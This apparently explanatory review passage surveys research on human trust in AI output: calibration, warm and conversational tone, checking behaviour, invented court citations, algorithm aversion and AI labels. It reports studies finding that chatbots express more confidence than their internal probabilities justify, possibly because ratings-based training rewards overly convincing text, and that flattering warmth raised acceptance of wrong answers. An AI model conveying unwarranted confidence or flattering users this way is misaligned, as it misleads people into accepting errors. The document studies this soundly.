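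The discrimination gap concerns how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The area under the curve (AUC) measures this as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect.

| Model and questions | AUC of the model's probabilities | AUC of people's estimates |
|---|---|---|
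| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o, trivia | 0.781 | 0.592 |

If plausibility follows two bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.59 corresponds to a d′ of about 0.3 and an AUC of 0.75 to a d′ of about 0.95. Either the explanation left out most of the information about an answer that was available in the model's probabilities, or people failed to pick it up.

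In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the stated certainty and length of the explanations. Each opened by stating that the model was sure, somewhat sure or not sure. Long explanations were typically 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones were about 24 to 34. A third version gave only the answer and the statement of certainty. People were more confident in answers with short explanations than in those with none, and more confident still in answers with long ones. But the extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUC, which measures that ability, was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the bare statements, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

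Participants were less confident when the model's text began with "I am not sure", which suggests that the ordinary explanations misled them partly because they contained so little doubt. The researchers then kept only the cases in which the stated certainty happened to match the model's own probability, and both gaps were smaller. Because they selected these cases from existing data, the result shows what matching the words to the probabilities could achieve, but they did not test a chatbot that does this.

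Judging the model's answers more accurately still didn't help participants answer more accurately themselves. On the multiple-choice questions, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. They could sometimes tell that an answer was doubtful, but they didn't know enough to pick a better one.

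The size of the overestimate depends partly on which questions the researchers chose. They deliberately included many that were difficult for the models, which answered only 50% to 63% of the questions correctly. A reader who assumed that a chatbot was as accurate as usual would have been overconfident here even after careful reading. This is less of a problem for the discrimination gap, because a general assumption about accuracy doesn't help anyone tell right answers from wrong ones. The models are also old, and newer ones may express doubt differently.

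Steyvers and colleagues suggest two reasons why models sound more confident than the probabilities they assign to their answers justify. First, developers train models on human ratings of their replies, and people tend to prefer long, detailed explanations, so the training may reward text that is too convincing. Second, once a model has produced an answer, it may generate whatever text fits best with that answer, which produces an argument for it. The study did not test either idea, but both would explain how a model could mislead people without anyone intending it.

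### Conversation and warmth

Chatbots also hold conversations, which most written sources can't. Liao and Sundar, in *Chat but Verify*, tested whether a conversational style makes false information more credible. They told 477 people that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each participant picked a question from a list, and the assistant replied with misinformation, in a style that was more conversational for some participants than for others. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, reports that one reply claimed ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer.

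Participants found the false information more credible when the assistant was more conversational. Liao and Sundar explain this with the "negative machine heuristic", the assumption that machines are mechanical and can't make subjective judgements or detect emotions. A conversational style made people less likely to apply it. If that is right, participants had a poor reason to be less wary, because that style has no bearing on whether a claim, such as that ginger treats cancer, is true.

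The experiment also compared ways of prompting people to check. One group saw only a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect. A second had to click a verification button before continuing, a third could choose whether to click one, and a fourth had no button. The icon alone didn't lower trust. Trust fell only among people who clicked a button, and nearly half of those given the choice did so.

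People who chose to click may have been more sceptical from the start, although this can't explain an effect among those who were required to click. A larger limitation is that all the assistant's replies were false, so the results can't show whether the button improved discernment or only made people doubt everything. There is some evidence that conversation harms discernment. Yazan and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Anderl and colleagues in which people found information more credible, and were worse at detecting inaccuracies in it, when it came in a conversation rather than in static text such as Wikipedia.

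Yazan and colleagues tested the effect of a warm tone while keeping the content the same. They asked 199 people six difficult factual questions, such as which South American country has the second-highest plant biodiversity, after Brazil. Each question came with a chatbot's answer, which was wrong half the time (for the biodiversity question, it named Venezuela instead of Colombia). About half the participants saw a neutral version. The others saw the same answer with the opening "Amazing question!", emojis, emotional words and an offer to explore the topic further.

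When the chatbot was wrong, the warm version roughly doubled the odds that people would choose its answer (p = 0.03). The estimated effect was similar when the chatbot was right, but fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.057). Warmth therefore looks like another influence on response bias. The warm version also didn't significantly reduce how many questions people got right when the chatbot was wrong, perhaps because many who rejected its answer chose another wrong one.

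### Whether people check

In the same experiment, each page had a button that opened a web search for the question, so checking took little effort. A browser extension recorded which sites people visited. Most participants were consistent, with 82 looking at websites other than AI tools on all six questions and 63 never doing so. The question itself and whether the chatbot was right hardly affected whether people checked. Participants who trusted chatbots more tended to check less often.

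This is a poor way to allocate effort, because checking every answer wastes time on the sound ones and checking none means accepting the bad ones. Discerning readers would check wrong answers more often than right ones, but these answers evidently gave people too few signs of which were wrong.

Looking at ordinary websites didn't predict higher accuracy either, whereas consulting another AI source did. The finding about websites may not apply to everyday searches, because the researchers chose questions on which sources conflict and took the chatbot's wrong answers from common misleading search results. People who searched could easily have found the same mistake and taken it as confirmation.

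On medical questions, checking seems to help more. Yazan and colleagues describe an experiment by Kim and colleagues (2024) in which people answered such questions with or without an AI system and could consult other sources. Those with the AI system checked other sources significantly less and gave fewer correct answers. Among them, searching the web reduced blind agreement and improved accuracy, but they were still less accurate than the people without AI.

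This differs from Shaw and Nave's result, where even a chatbot that was wrong half the time slightly raised average accuracy. The difference is probably that Shaw and Nave's participants had only their own reasoning, which often failed, while Kim and colleagues' participants could look things up and were less likely to do so when given a ready answer. For medical questions, a chatbot should therefore be compared with what a person would have found elsewhere, since one that is more accurate than their unaided guess may still leave them worse off.

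### Invented citations in court

Court records show people accepting false AI output when their money or reputation is at stake. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. The database contained an estimated 712 cases at the end of 2025 (*AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, Bloomberg Government, 2025) and 2,334 by 23 November 2026 (*Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, Robert, 2026). Most of the cases involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers (*How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, Hicks, 2026).

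Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* recounts that the lawyers in the 2023 case with six non-existent precedents stood by the citations when the other side and the court questioned them. They submitted supposed copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also generated. The judge found that they had acted in bad faith, citing "acts of conscious avoidance", and fined them and their firm $5,000. Over-trust may explain the original brief, but by the end they had good reason to doubt the citations and a motive not to check them.

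Even experienced lawyers make this mistake, and they can do so without setting out to use a chatbot. *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026), a blog post, quotes a Guardian report that a senior prosecutor in England cited an imaginary case before the High Court. The newspaper understands that the citation came from an AI answer that appeared during an internet search. Two judges called the prosecutor's explanation "unsatisfactory".

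The total can't be used to work out how often people over-trust AI, because nobody knows how many filings people prepared with AI and checked properly, or how many invented citations went unnoticed. Charlotin told Robert that he doesn't think there are many cases, all things considered.

The number of cases also seems to be falling. Charlotin recorded 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Part of the fall may be due to delays in finding cases. The database now holds 944 cases from before 2026 (2,334 in total, minus 1,390 from 2026), over 200 more than it held at the end of 2025. If those older cases were found late, more from recent months probably will be too. Charlotin largely credits better AI models and tools for the decline. Lawyers are still using AI. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates, mostly law students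 working at firms, said they used it at work, up from 80% a year earlier.

If invented citations have become rarer because models have improved, the decline doesn't mean that people have become more careful. Invented cases are among the easiest errors to catch, since a free online search will show whether a case exists. Hicks describes mistakes that are much harder to see. In a test of AI-written briefs, even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily, dropped strong arguments from earlier filings or relied on decisions that courts had since set aside. AI can also cite a real case for a point the case doesn't establish. Someone has to read the case to find that error. To spot a needless concession, they have to know the client's position well enough to have written the brief themselves.

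## How trust changes after errors and feedback

Errors can lower trust a lot, but only when people notice them. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments in which people bet on either a statistical model's forecasts or a person's. In some experiments, participants used application files to predict how well business students had done. In others, they ranked US states by their number of airline passengers. In the main design, some participants first saw a series of the model's forecasts and how each turned out. Others saw only human forecasts, both kinds, or neither. The model was more accurate in every experiment, so betting on it paid more on average.

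The largest experiment had 1,036 participants and used the airline task. The model's forecasts were off by about 4 ranks on average, and the participants' own forecasts were off by about 8. The counts used for this table come from *Reproducing the original findings*, a re-analysis of the data.

| Forecasts seen before betting | Participants | Bet on the model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 267 | 54% |
| Only their own | 261 | 60% |
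| Only the model's | 253 | 44% |
| Both | 255 | 42% |

Seeing the model's forecasts made people less likely to bet on it, even though most of those who also saw human forecasts had just seen the model do better. Seeing their own, larger mistakes didn't make them less likely to bet on their own forecasts.

Some of the lost confidence was justified. People who had seen no forecasts expected the model to rank about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it managed about 6. Those who had seen its forecasts expected about 15, which was still too high but closer. They still rated their confidence in the model above their confidence in themselves (about 3.4 against 2.9 on a five-point scale), yet most bet on themselves, and so made worse choices than people who had seen no forecasts.

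### When people stay with an imperfect algorithm

These bets were all or nothing, but *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2020) found that people were much more willing to use a model they could adjust. In one experiment, 288 participants forecast students' scores on a maths test, knowing that the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Only 32% chose the model when they couldn't change its forecasts. When they could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, 76% chose it, and they moved the forecasts by less than 5 on average. In a later experiment, being able to adjust the forecasts also kept people from losing confidence in the model after it made mistakes.

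People may also give up on an algorithm because they expect it to repeat its mistakes. In seven experiments, Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) found that people tend to assume algorithms can't learn from errors, and that they are less averse to an algorithm when told it can.

Feedback can even increase reliance. *The Confidence Equation*, in the Journal of Management Studies, describes six studies in which people rated companies' credit over several sessions and learned how accurate they and an AI adviser had been. Over time, their first guesses moved closer to the AI's and they gave its advice more weight, though most settled on a rating between their own and the AI's. These participants could combine the AI's judgement with their own, so the aversion found in 2015 probably came partly from having to choose one or the other.

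*Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021) reports that users trusted an AI system more as they watched it perform well. But when following it had made an answer worse, they trusted it less on the next task and tended to answer that task less accurately.

### A simple rule for gaining and losing trust

A short formula shows how the same person can trust an AI system too much and later too little:

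trust = (a + right answers seen) / (a + b + right answers seen + w × errors noticed)

Here a and b represent the person's starting view, and w is how heavily an error counts compared with a right answer. Someone with a = 8 and b = 2 starts with a trust of 0.80, as if they had already seen eight right answers and two wrong ones. Suppose they then see ten more answers. They count any error they don't notice as a right answer.

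| AI's actual answers | Errors noticed | Weight of an error | Calculation | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 right, 1 wrong | 1 | 1 | 17 / 20 | 0.85 |
| 9 right, 1 wrong | 1 | 5 | 17 / 24 | 0.71 |
| 7 right, 3 wrong | 0 | Any | 18 / 20 | 0.90 |

If errors count five times as much as right answers, the person under-trusts a system that is right 90% of the time. If they miss the errors, they over-trust one that is right only 70% of the time, and end up trusting the worse system more. Suppose the person in the last row goes back over the ten answers and finds all three mistakes. With w = 5, their trust falls from 0.90 to 15/32, or about 0.47. They now under-trust the system, although its accuracy was 70% throughout.

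This rule is an illustration with invented numbers, but researchers have tested similar models. The model in Guo and Yang (2020), *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, also adds one amount to a running total for each success and another for each failure. On data from 39 people who worked with four simulated drones, it predicted reported trust with a typical error of 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1. For most people, a failure counted more than a success. However, Guo and Yang sorted participants into three types (the "Bayesian decision maker", the "oscillator" and the "disbeliever"), so a single set of weights won't describe everyone.

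Their model assumes that people observe every success and failure. In that case, trust in a system with accuracy r eventually settles at:

long-run trust = r / (r + w × (1 − r))

With r = 0.9 and w = 5, trust settles at 0.64, so more experience would not correct the under-trust. If the person noticed only about 22% of the errors, their trust would settle at 0.90, the right level, but only because the errors they missed happened to offset their overreaction to the ones they noticed.

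The rule also implies that an error reduces trust more when trust is high, because the loss is a fixed share of current trust for a given amount of experience. *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018) reports this pattern among people watching a robot clear a table. Under the rule, long experience makes the loss smaller, since each new error is a smaller part of the total.

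### Whether late errors cost more than early ones

The rule only counts errors, so their order doesn't affect the final level of trust. Experiments suggest that order does matter, but their results conflict on how.

In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) showed 364 people a series of 14 images with an AI system's verdict on each. Participants imagined they were screening for military threats or for social media posts harmful to children. Most saw one false alarm, either severe or mild, at the start, at the end or at a random point, and the rest saw none. When the error came at the end, average trust on a five-point scale was 2.72 if it was severe and 3.35 if it was mild.

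With severe and mild errors combined, though, early and late errors had nearly the same effect (3.11 and 3.01). Individual groups differed significantly only in the military setting, where a severe final error lowered trust by 0.85 points compared with no error. The most direct comparison, between a severe error at the start and one at the end, was not among the significant differences. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a severe late error lowers trust, and weaker evidence that it lowers trust more than the same error made earlier. Participants gave their ratings after the last image, so those who saw the error there had no later correct verdicts to reassure them.

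*The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust* (Nourani, King and Ragan, 2020) found that early errors did lasting damage to trust among people who knew the subject. Its 116 participants reviewed a system's labels for 40 photographs of insects and similar animals, of which 19 were correct and 21 wrong. Some participants saw the correct labels first, and others saw the wrong ones first. Among people who had studied insects, those who saw the errors first reported lower trust on average over the session. The lower average alone is weak evidence of lasting damage, because they spent the first half looking at mistakes, which would lower the average even for someone following the rule above. But their trust also changed less than that of trained people who saw the correct labels first and adjusted their trust as the errors appeared. Novices trusted the system too much in either order, because they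 couldn't recognise the errors.

These results may be compatible. An early error can make a knowledgeable user wary for the rest of the session, while a late error is still fresh in the user's memory when a researcher asks for a rating.

### What people can learn from feedback

So far, feedback has mostly raised or lowered trust. It can also improve discernment, as it did when combined with payment for Shaw and Nave's participants. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) tested whether people can learn to interpret an AI system's misleading confidence scores.

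On each of 50 trials, 200 participants watched moving coloured dots for one second, then saw an AI's answer as to which colour was most common, with a confidence score. They judged whether the AI was right and immediately found out. The colours were equally common, so participants could succeed only by learning what the scores meant. The AI was right half the time, and someone who used the scores perfectly could have judged 97% of its answers correctly. Participants were randomly assigned one of four kinds of score.

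| Confidence scores | Correct judgements, first 10 trials | Correct judgements, last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (higher when the AI was wrong) | 42% | 69% |

People got better at telling right answers from wrong ones, rather than simply becoming more suspicious. With standard scores, they accepted more right answers (from 72% to 90%) and fewer wrong ones (from 48% to 18%), which raised d′, a measure of this ability, from about 0.6 to 2.2. With reversed scores, d′ rose from about −0.4 to 1.0. It was negative at the start because the scores led people to accept wrong answers more often than right ones.

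Li and Steyvers explain the learning with a model that has two adjustable parts:

log odds that the AI is right, as the person sees it = baseline trust + sensitivity × log odds implied by the AI's stated confidence

When scores were too high or too low, people could correct for them mainly by changing their baseline trust. Reversed scores required a negative sensitivity, meaning that people had to trust an answer less when its score was higher. In the reversed group, 44% were still judging no more than 60% of answers correctly over the last 20 trials, compared with under 15% in each of the other groups. Their average sensitivity had fallen to about zero, which suggests that they had largely stopped using the scores but hadn't learned to reverse them.

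The model also shows that an error doesn't always change trust more than a success does. When scores were too high, baseline trust changed faster after the AI was wrong (a learning rate of 0.46, versus 0.29 after it was right). When scores were too low, it changed faster after the AI was right (0.51, versus 0.14 after it was wrong). The weight w in the simple rule should therefore depend on what people already expect, since they learn most from surprises.

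These participants had a numerical score that contained nearly all the information they needed, and they learned the correct answer seconds after every judgement. Chatbot users rarely get either. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) reports a study without that feedback. The researchers showed 418 UK adults 15 cases in which an AI system assessed a skin lesion for melanoma. Participants saw the system's scores and a map of the areas that had influenced it, but never the correct diagnosis. Their trust did not become detectably better calibrated with experience, although the researchers couldn't fit a reliable statistical model of how calibration changed over time.

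Ventura and colleagues also varied what people learned at the start. Some saw no examples of the system's predictions, while others saw confident ones, unconfident ones or one of each. A fifth group also learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the prediction, even though the lesion was the same. Only this disclosure reliably affected calibration, and it did so in ratings of individual cases but not in a general trust questionnaire. Its effect was inconsistent across their measures of accuracy.

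The set of 15 cases people saw explained 6.4% of the variation in their trust ratings, and the introduction explained 5.4%. The gap was much larger for how well case ratings were calibrated, at about 31% against about 3%, but that comparison is misleading. The calibration score was partly the distance between a person's trust and the AI's accuracy on that person's own set, so two people with identical trust could get different scores.

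### Why experience with current models teaches so little

Even people who check answers carefully may learn little from a chatbot's record, because current models make few mistakes on simple questions and those mistakes are hard to predict. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture are not steaming. The questions came in groups of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times.

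The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. The researchers estimated that the same models would get all four variants of a question right, on four tries each, an average of only 85.8% of the time. At 97% accuracy, if errors are independent, a user has about a 54% chance of seeing no mistakes in 20 answers. A user who sees a mistake early gets a very different impression of the same model.

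A user who sees a model fail also learns little about where it will fail next. When one of the 12 best models made a mistake on one question in a group of four variants, it usually answered the other three correctly on all six tries. So a user can't safely assume that a chatbot's result on one question will hold for a slightly different one. Asking the same question again would expose some errors but not all, since models failed some questions on every try. Many mistakes are also easy to overlook. In about 40% of the cases where a model failed a question, its answer was off by one or had a single wrong element.

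People's sense of how hard a question is is also a poor guide to whether a model will answer it correctly. Kelly and colleagues found that the kinds of question people got wrong most often tended to be the ones models answered most accurately, and vice versa. People were most accurate on questions about images, where models were least accurate. Someone who sees a chatbot miscount the coffee mugs in an image may reasonably conclude that it can't be trusted with logic, which these models almost always get right.

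The researchers chose questions that at least one model had gotten wrong, so these failure rates are probably higher than for simple questions in general. Rarer errors would make a chatbot more useful but give its users fewer chances to learn when to doubt it.

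## What an AI label does to belief

People rarely learn from using a chatbot which of its answers to doubt. Lawmakers and platforms have turned to AI labels, hoping people will read more carefully when they know AI produced something. But a label gives the origin of a text or image, not its accuracy, so it may make readers more suspicious without making them more careful.

As in the weight-guessing experiment, researchers isolate suspicion by keeping the content the same and varying only its stated source. Comparing real human articles with real AI articles wouldn't do this, since one set may simply be better. The fullest design shows human and AI texts under both labels, which gives two separate measures:

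effect of the true source = average rating of AI texts − average rating of human texts

effect of the label = average rating under the AI label − average rating under the human label

Many experiments use only human-made items. Such experiments can measure the effect of the label but not of the true source, as *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) points out.

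### News articles

In the journal *Cyberpsychology, Behavior, and Social Networking*, Kim, Lee and Park pooled 41 effect sizes from 31 studies of news. People rated both the source and the message as slightly less credible when the label named AI rather than a human as the author. Wang and Huang's earlier meta-analysis of 30 experiments, *The Impact of Machine Authorship on News Audience Perceptions*, also found a small negative effect on credibility.

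The results of another review seem to conflict with this. *When news is “written by artificial intelligence”* covers 47 studies, of which 28 reported a clear direction of effect on credibility. Most found no effect, or one that depended on the circumstances. But counting how many studies found an effect tends to miss small effects. If an AI label lowered ratings by d = 0.2 and every study had 100 people in each group, only about 29% of the studies would find a statistically significant penalty. Most would look like evidence of no effect, though a meta-analysis that pooled them could still detect the penalty.

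Kim and colleagues also tested three possible reasons why results vary between studies, and only the article's true authorship made a significant difference. The penalty for an AI label was larger when a human had written the article than when AI had. The reason is unclear, because studies that used human articles may differ from the others in further ways. Since accurate AI labels go only on AI-written text, experiments that put AI labels on human articles probably exaggerate the effect of accurate labelling. They are a better guide to what happens when readers wrongly suspect a journalist of using AI.

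### Literature and short stories

In *The Human-Authorship Halo*, Haverals and Martin (2026) asked 556 people and 13 language models to choose which passage in a pair better matched a given style, such as Cockney or a sonnet. Both short passages told the same story, about a quarrel on a bus, in that style. One came from an English translation of Raymond Queneau's 1947 book *Exercises in Style*, and the other from GPT-4.

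| Labels shown | People who chose the AI passage | AI judges that chose the AI passage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |

People slightly preferred the AI passages when nothing was labeled, but not when the labels were correct. Haverals and Martin measure bias as the difference in the AI passages' share of preferences between swapped and correct labels, which was 13.7 percentage points for people. This difference combines two shifts, because swapping the labels both removes the AI label from an AI passage and adds a human one. Compared with no labels, correct labels lowered the AI passages' share by 7.5 points and swapped labels raised it by 6.2.

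Some of this bias may come from respect for a famous writer, since the human label named Queneau. Haverals and Martin repeated the test with the neutral labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", but only on the AI judges, which showed a similar bias.

The AI judges' bias was 34.3 points, about two and a half times people's. Haverals and Martin suggest that the models absorbed a human prejudice in training. But *Label Over Logic?* (2026), which tested judgements of logical fallacies in identical arguments, found that the labels influenced people more than they influenced models.

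The largest body of evidence on creative writing comes from Raj, Berg and Seamans. In *Art-ificial Intelligence* (2023), they reported that disclosing AI use had no meaningful effect on how people rated content. But in 16 later experiments with 27,491 people, described in *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, they consistently found lower ratings when people believed that AI had written a piece or helped to write it. The average drop was 6.2%, according to Michigan Ross, the University of Michigan's business school.

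*Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026) found no reliable penalty for labeling short fiction as AI-written. The 254 participants each read one of two stories of about 200 words, both written by Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On a seven-point scale, the average rating was 4.72 with a human author's name, 4.52 with an AI label and 4.37 with no author line.

Todasco and Cesare's result hardly contradicts the larger project's. Their AI-labelled stories scored 4.2% lower than the human-labelled ones (a d of about 0.14), close to the larger project's 6.2%, but with about 80 people per group, they couldn't distinguish a gap that size from zero. The low score for unlabelled stories doesn't fit a simple penalty for AI, but it could also be due to chance.

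The average also combines different reactions. People with negative views of AI were less willing to recommend a story when it had an AI label, while people with positive views were about equally willing with or without the label.

### Whether perceived effort explains the penalty

People often judge a work partly by how much effort they think it took, which psychologists call the effort heuristic. Labels change this impression. Todasco and Cesare's participants estimated that the author had spent 148 minutes on a story with a human label, 75 minutes on an unlabelled one and 6 minutes on one with an AI label. Within each group, people who guessed a longer time also tended to enjoy the story more.

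If perceived effort strongly affected enjoyment, such a large drop in perceived effort should have made the AI-labelled stories much less enjoyable. Todasco and Cesare estimated how far the drop should have reduced enjoyment of each story. For one story, the estimate was 0.6 points, and enjoyment did fall by about that much, from 5.44 to 4.88. For the other, the estimate was a full point, but enjoyment was about the same under the AI label (4.88) and the human label (4.79). The difference between the stories could be due to chance, but overall the results give little support to the effort explanation.

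Someone who likes a story may assume that its author worked hard on it, which could explain the correlation between perceived effort and enjoyment. Todasco and Cesare asked people to guess the effort but didn't vary it, so they can't rule this out. A direct test would keep the label the same and vary the writing time that readers are told.

There may be no single explanation of the AI-label penalty for every kind of content, because effort and authenticity matter more in a story than in a headline. In the 16 experiments on creative writing, the penalty was linked to how authentic the work seemed. Altay and Gilardi's *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (2024) attributes doubt about labelled headlines to an assumption that AI did all the work without human supervision.

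### Advice about relationships

*Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (Festor, Snels and Kleinberg, 2026) found that the quality of the text mattered more than the label. The researchers took 100 messages to a friend facing a break-up, half written by people and half by GPT-4, and varied both the true source and the label. In the first experiment, people rated GPT-4's advice as better whatever the label (d = 0.41). The labels had no significant effect under the researchers' strict threshold. Even when every message was correctly labelled, the AI advice scored 3.91 out of 5 and the human advice 3.64.

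This null result was partly due to a weak label. The researchers excluded the 31% of participants who couldn't correctly recall at the end what they had been told about the author in the instructions. In the second experiment, which had 500 participants after exclusions, every page repeated the label beside an icon. The AI label lowered ratings of the advice's quality (d = 0.26) and of how far the author seemed to share the friend's feelings (d = 0.21). It didn't significantly affect whether the author seemed to understand those feelings or to care.

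A more noticeable label therefore produced a small penalty. GPT-4's advantage in quality was about twice as large (d = 0.53). The researchers had selected the messages that seemed most human, however, so both results may be less typical of ordinary advice. Dropping people who forget the label is reasonable for measuring its effect once noticed, but it overstates the effect on a real audience, many of whom won't notice the label.

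Labels may also matter less when readers have no reason to compare sources. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* describes an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, who showed people identical human-written Airbnb profiles. Attributing a profile to AI lowered trust only when people believed they were seeing a mix of human and AI profiles.

### Lower ratings without less influence

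People can rate a message lower and still be persuaded by it. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) measured persuasion directly in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*. They asked 1,601 Americans how much they supported a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes, then showed them a message in favour of it and asked again. GPT-4o wrote all the messages, but some participants were told the author was an expert AI model, some were told it was a human policy expert, and some were told nothing about the author.

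The messages raised support by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The AI label made almost no difference compared with no label (0.11 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.73 to 1.96). At the lower end of that interval, the label would have removed about 18% of the persuasive effect. The shift was 1.04 points smaller with the AI label than with the human label, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The labels didn't significantly affect how accurate people thought the message was or whether they intended to share it.

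Disbelief in the label doesn't explain this, since 94.6% of the people who saw the AI label believed it. The comparison with no label is also the more useful one for policy, because most proposals would leave human work unlabelled. But people don't always assume that unlabelled text is human. Among participants who saw no label, 39% thought a person had written the message, 31% thought AI had, and the rest were unsure.

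The label called the AI system an expert, which may have helped it. The messages relied on evidence and expert endorsements. Gallegos and colleagues expect a larger penalty for AI messages with a more personal, human style.

*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) found a similar split between ratings and opinions in a representative sample of 3,861 British adults. Participants read an article about universal basic income, laid out like a BBC News page. For half of them, a statement at the end said that ChatGPT had generated the article. The label lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.16 points on a five-point scale and slightly reduced interest in the policy. Support for the policy didn't change significantly.

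Wang and colleagues' study is weaker evidence about persuasion than the American experiment. They didn't measure support before people read the article, and every group read one, so we can't tell whether the article persuaded anyone. If it didn't, the label could not have reduced its influence.

The British experiment suggests that the penalty depends on familiarity. Half the participants first read a short explanation of generative AI. Among them, the label lowered perceived accuracy by about 0.08 points, compared with about 0.24 among the rest. The experiment took place in mid-2024, when many British adults knew little about the technology, so the penalty may have shrunk since.

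The effect of a label probably also depends on whether the content serves as an argument or as evidence. A reader can weigh an argument for a policy without knowing who wrote it, but a photograph of an event persuades people because they think a camera recorded it. Learning that AI generated it removes that reason to believe it. Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues tested labels on this kind of content in *Labeling AI-generated media online* (2025), showing 7,579 Americans social media posts with AI-generated images that fact-checkers or journalists had identified as misleading. Labels lowered belief in the posts' claims by 0.21 standard deviations in one experiment and 0.25 in another.

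### When a label made false posts more credible

Every post in those image experiments was misleading, so they can't show whether labels help people tell accurate posts from misleading ones. A 2024 experiment in China tested both kinds. Its 433 participants each rated eight health posts in the style of the social network Weibo. ChatGPT had written all eight, but four were accurate and four repeated known rumours. Each post appeared at random with or without a red notice identifying it as AI-generated.

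On a five-point scale, the notice lowered the credibility of true posts by 0.21 points and raised that of false posts by 0.71. People rated true posts about 0.84 points above false ones without the notice, but with it they rated false posts 0.09 points higher, a difference that could be due to chance. The notice therefore removed people's ability to tell true posts from false ones, rather than just shifting their response bias.

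The researchers had predicted the opposite of both results. They suggest that the notice made false claims seem objective, because people see machines as unbiased, but made true explanations seem cold and impersonal. They add that Chinese audiences tend to view AI more favourably than Western ones. This explanation requires the same notice to have opposite effects on similar posts. A simpler possibility is that the notice made people less sure of their own judgement, which moved their ratings of both true and false posts towards the middle.

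Only four posts were false, two about food safety and two about preventing disease. For people with average attitudes to AI, the notice raised the credibility of the food rumours by 1.05 points. Since the average rise was 0.71, the rise for the disease rumours must have been about 0.37. The two food posts therefore account for most of the effect. The researchers found no significant sign that individual posts drove the result, but acknowledge that they had too few posts for a strong test.

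Larger studies in other countries suggest instead that labels reduce belief in false content. Wittenberg and colleagues found that labels lowered belief in two experiments, which used 14 and 29 different posts. They also describe Altay and Gilardi's finding that AI labels made headlines seem less accurate, whether they were true or false. The Chinese result is a good reason to test labels on true and false content together, but until others repeat it with more posts, it is weak evidence that labels generally make falsehoods more credible. Labels may also change how much people believe nearby unlabelled items, which none of these figures measure.

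The evidence that labels reduce belief in true content is stronger, since the effect appeared in both the study in China and the headline experiments. Some reduction is reasonable if AI-generated posts on a platform are wrong more often than other posts and readers know nothing else about the post they are judging. But the same reduction is too large for a reliable source that uses AI, and a plain AI label doesn't show readers which sources are reliable.

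### Wording and detail

A label can describe how content was made or warn that it may mislead. In Wittenberg and colleagues' first experiment, labeling images as AI-generated lowered belief by 0.14 standard deviations, while labeling them as manipulated lowered it by 0.27. In the second experiment, a label that both identified the image as AI-generated and warned that it could mislead people lowered belief by 0.34. The plain AI label had little effect on whether people said they would share or otherwise engage with the post.

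The stronger labels suit misleading images, but someone has to identify those images first. A platform that put the same warning on every AI-generated picture would also discredit harmless ones.

Small changes in a label's wording can also change whom readers credit with the ideas. In *Label Over Logic?*, participants took "human with AI assistance" to mean human ideas that AI had polished, and "AI with human assistance" to mean AI ideas that a human had refined.

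*Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (Prajod, Cools and colleagues, 2026), a small laboratory study, found no sign that a fuller account of the human's role reduces distrust of labelled news. Such an account should help if people distrust labelled news because they assume that AI did everything. Participants read news articles with no disclosure, then articles with either a one-line statement or a paragraph that described what the AI tool had done, confirmed that a human editor had reviewed the article, and gave an address for reporting errors.

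| | No disclosure | One line | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the article (out of 15) | 10.3 | 10.4 | 9.9 |
| Willing to subscribe | 50% | 44% | 28% |
| Source checks per article | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.46 |

Yet 22 of the 34 people in the analysis said they preferred the detailed version. The fall in trust was statistically significant only for lifestyle articles, and the fall in subscriptions only when the disclosure described heavy use of AI. Everyone read the articles without a disclosure first, so some of the change may reflect boredom or practice. The study shows that people can ask for more information and then react badly to it, but it is too small to show that detail backfires.

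In interviews, participants mentioned interest in the topic more often than trust as a reason for checking sources, so the rise in source checks may not mean that people read more carefully.

### People who admit to using AI

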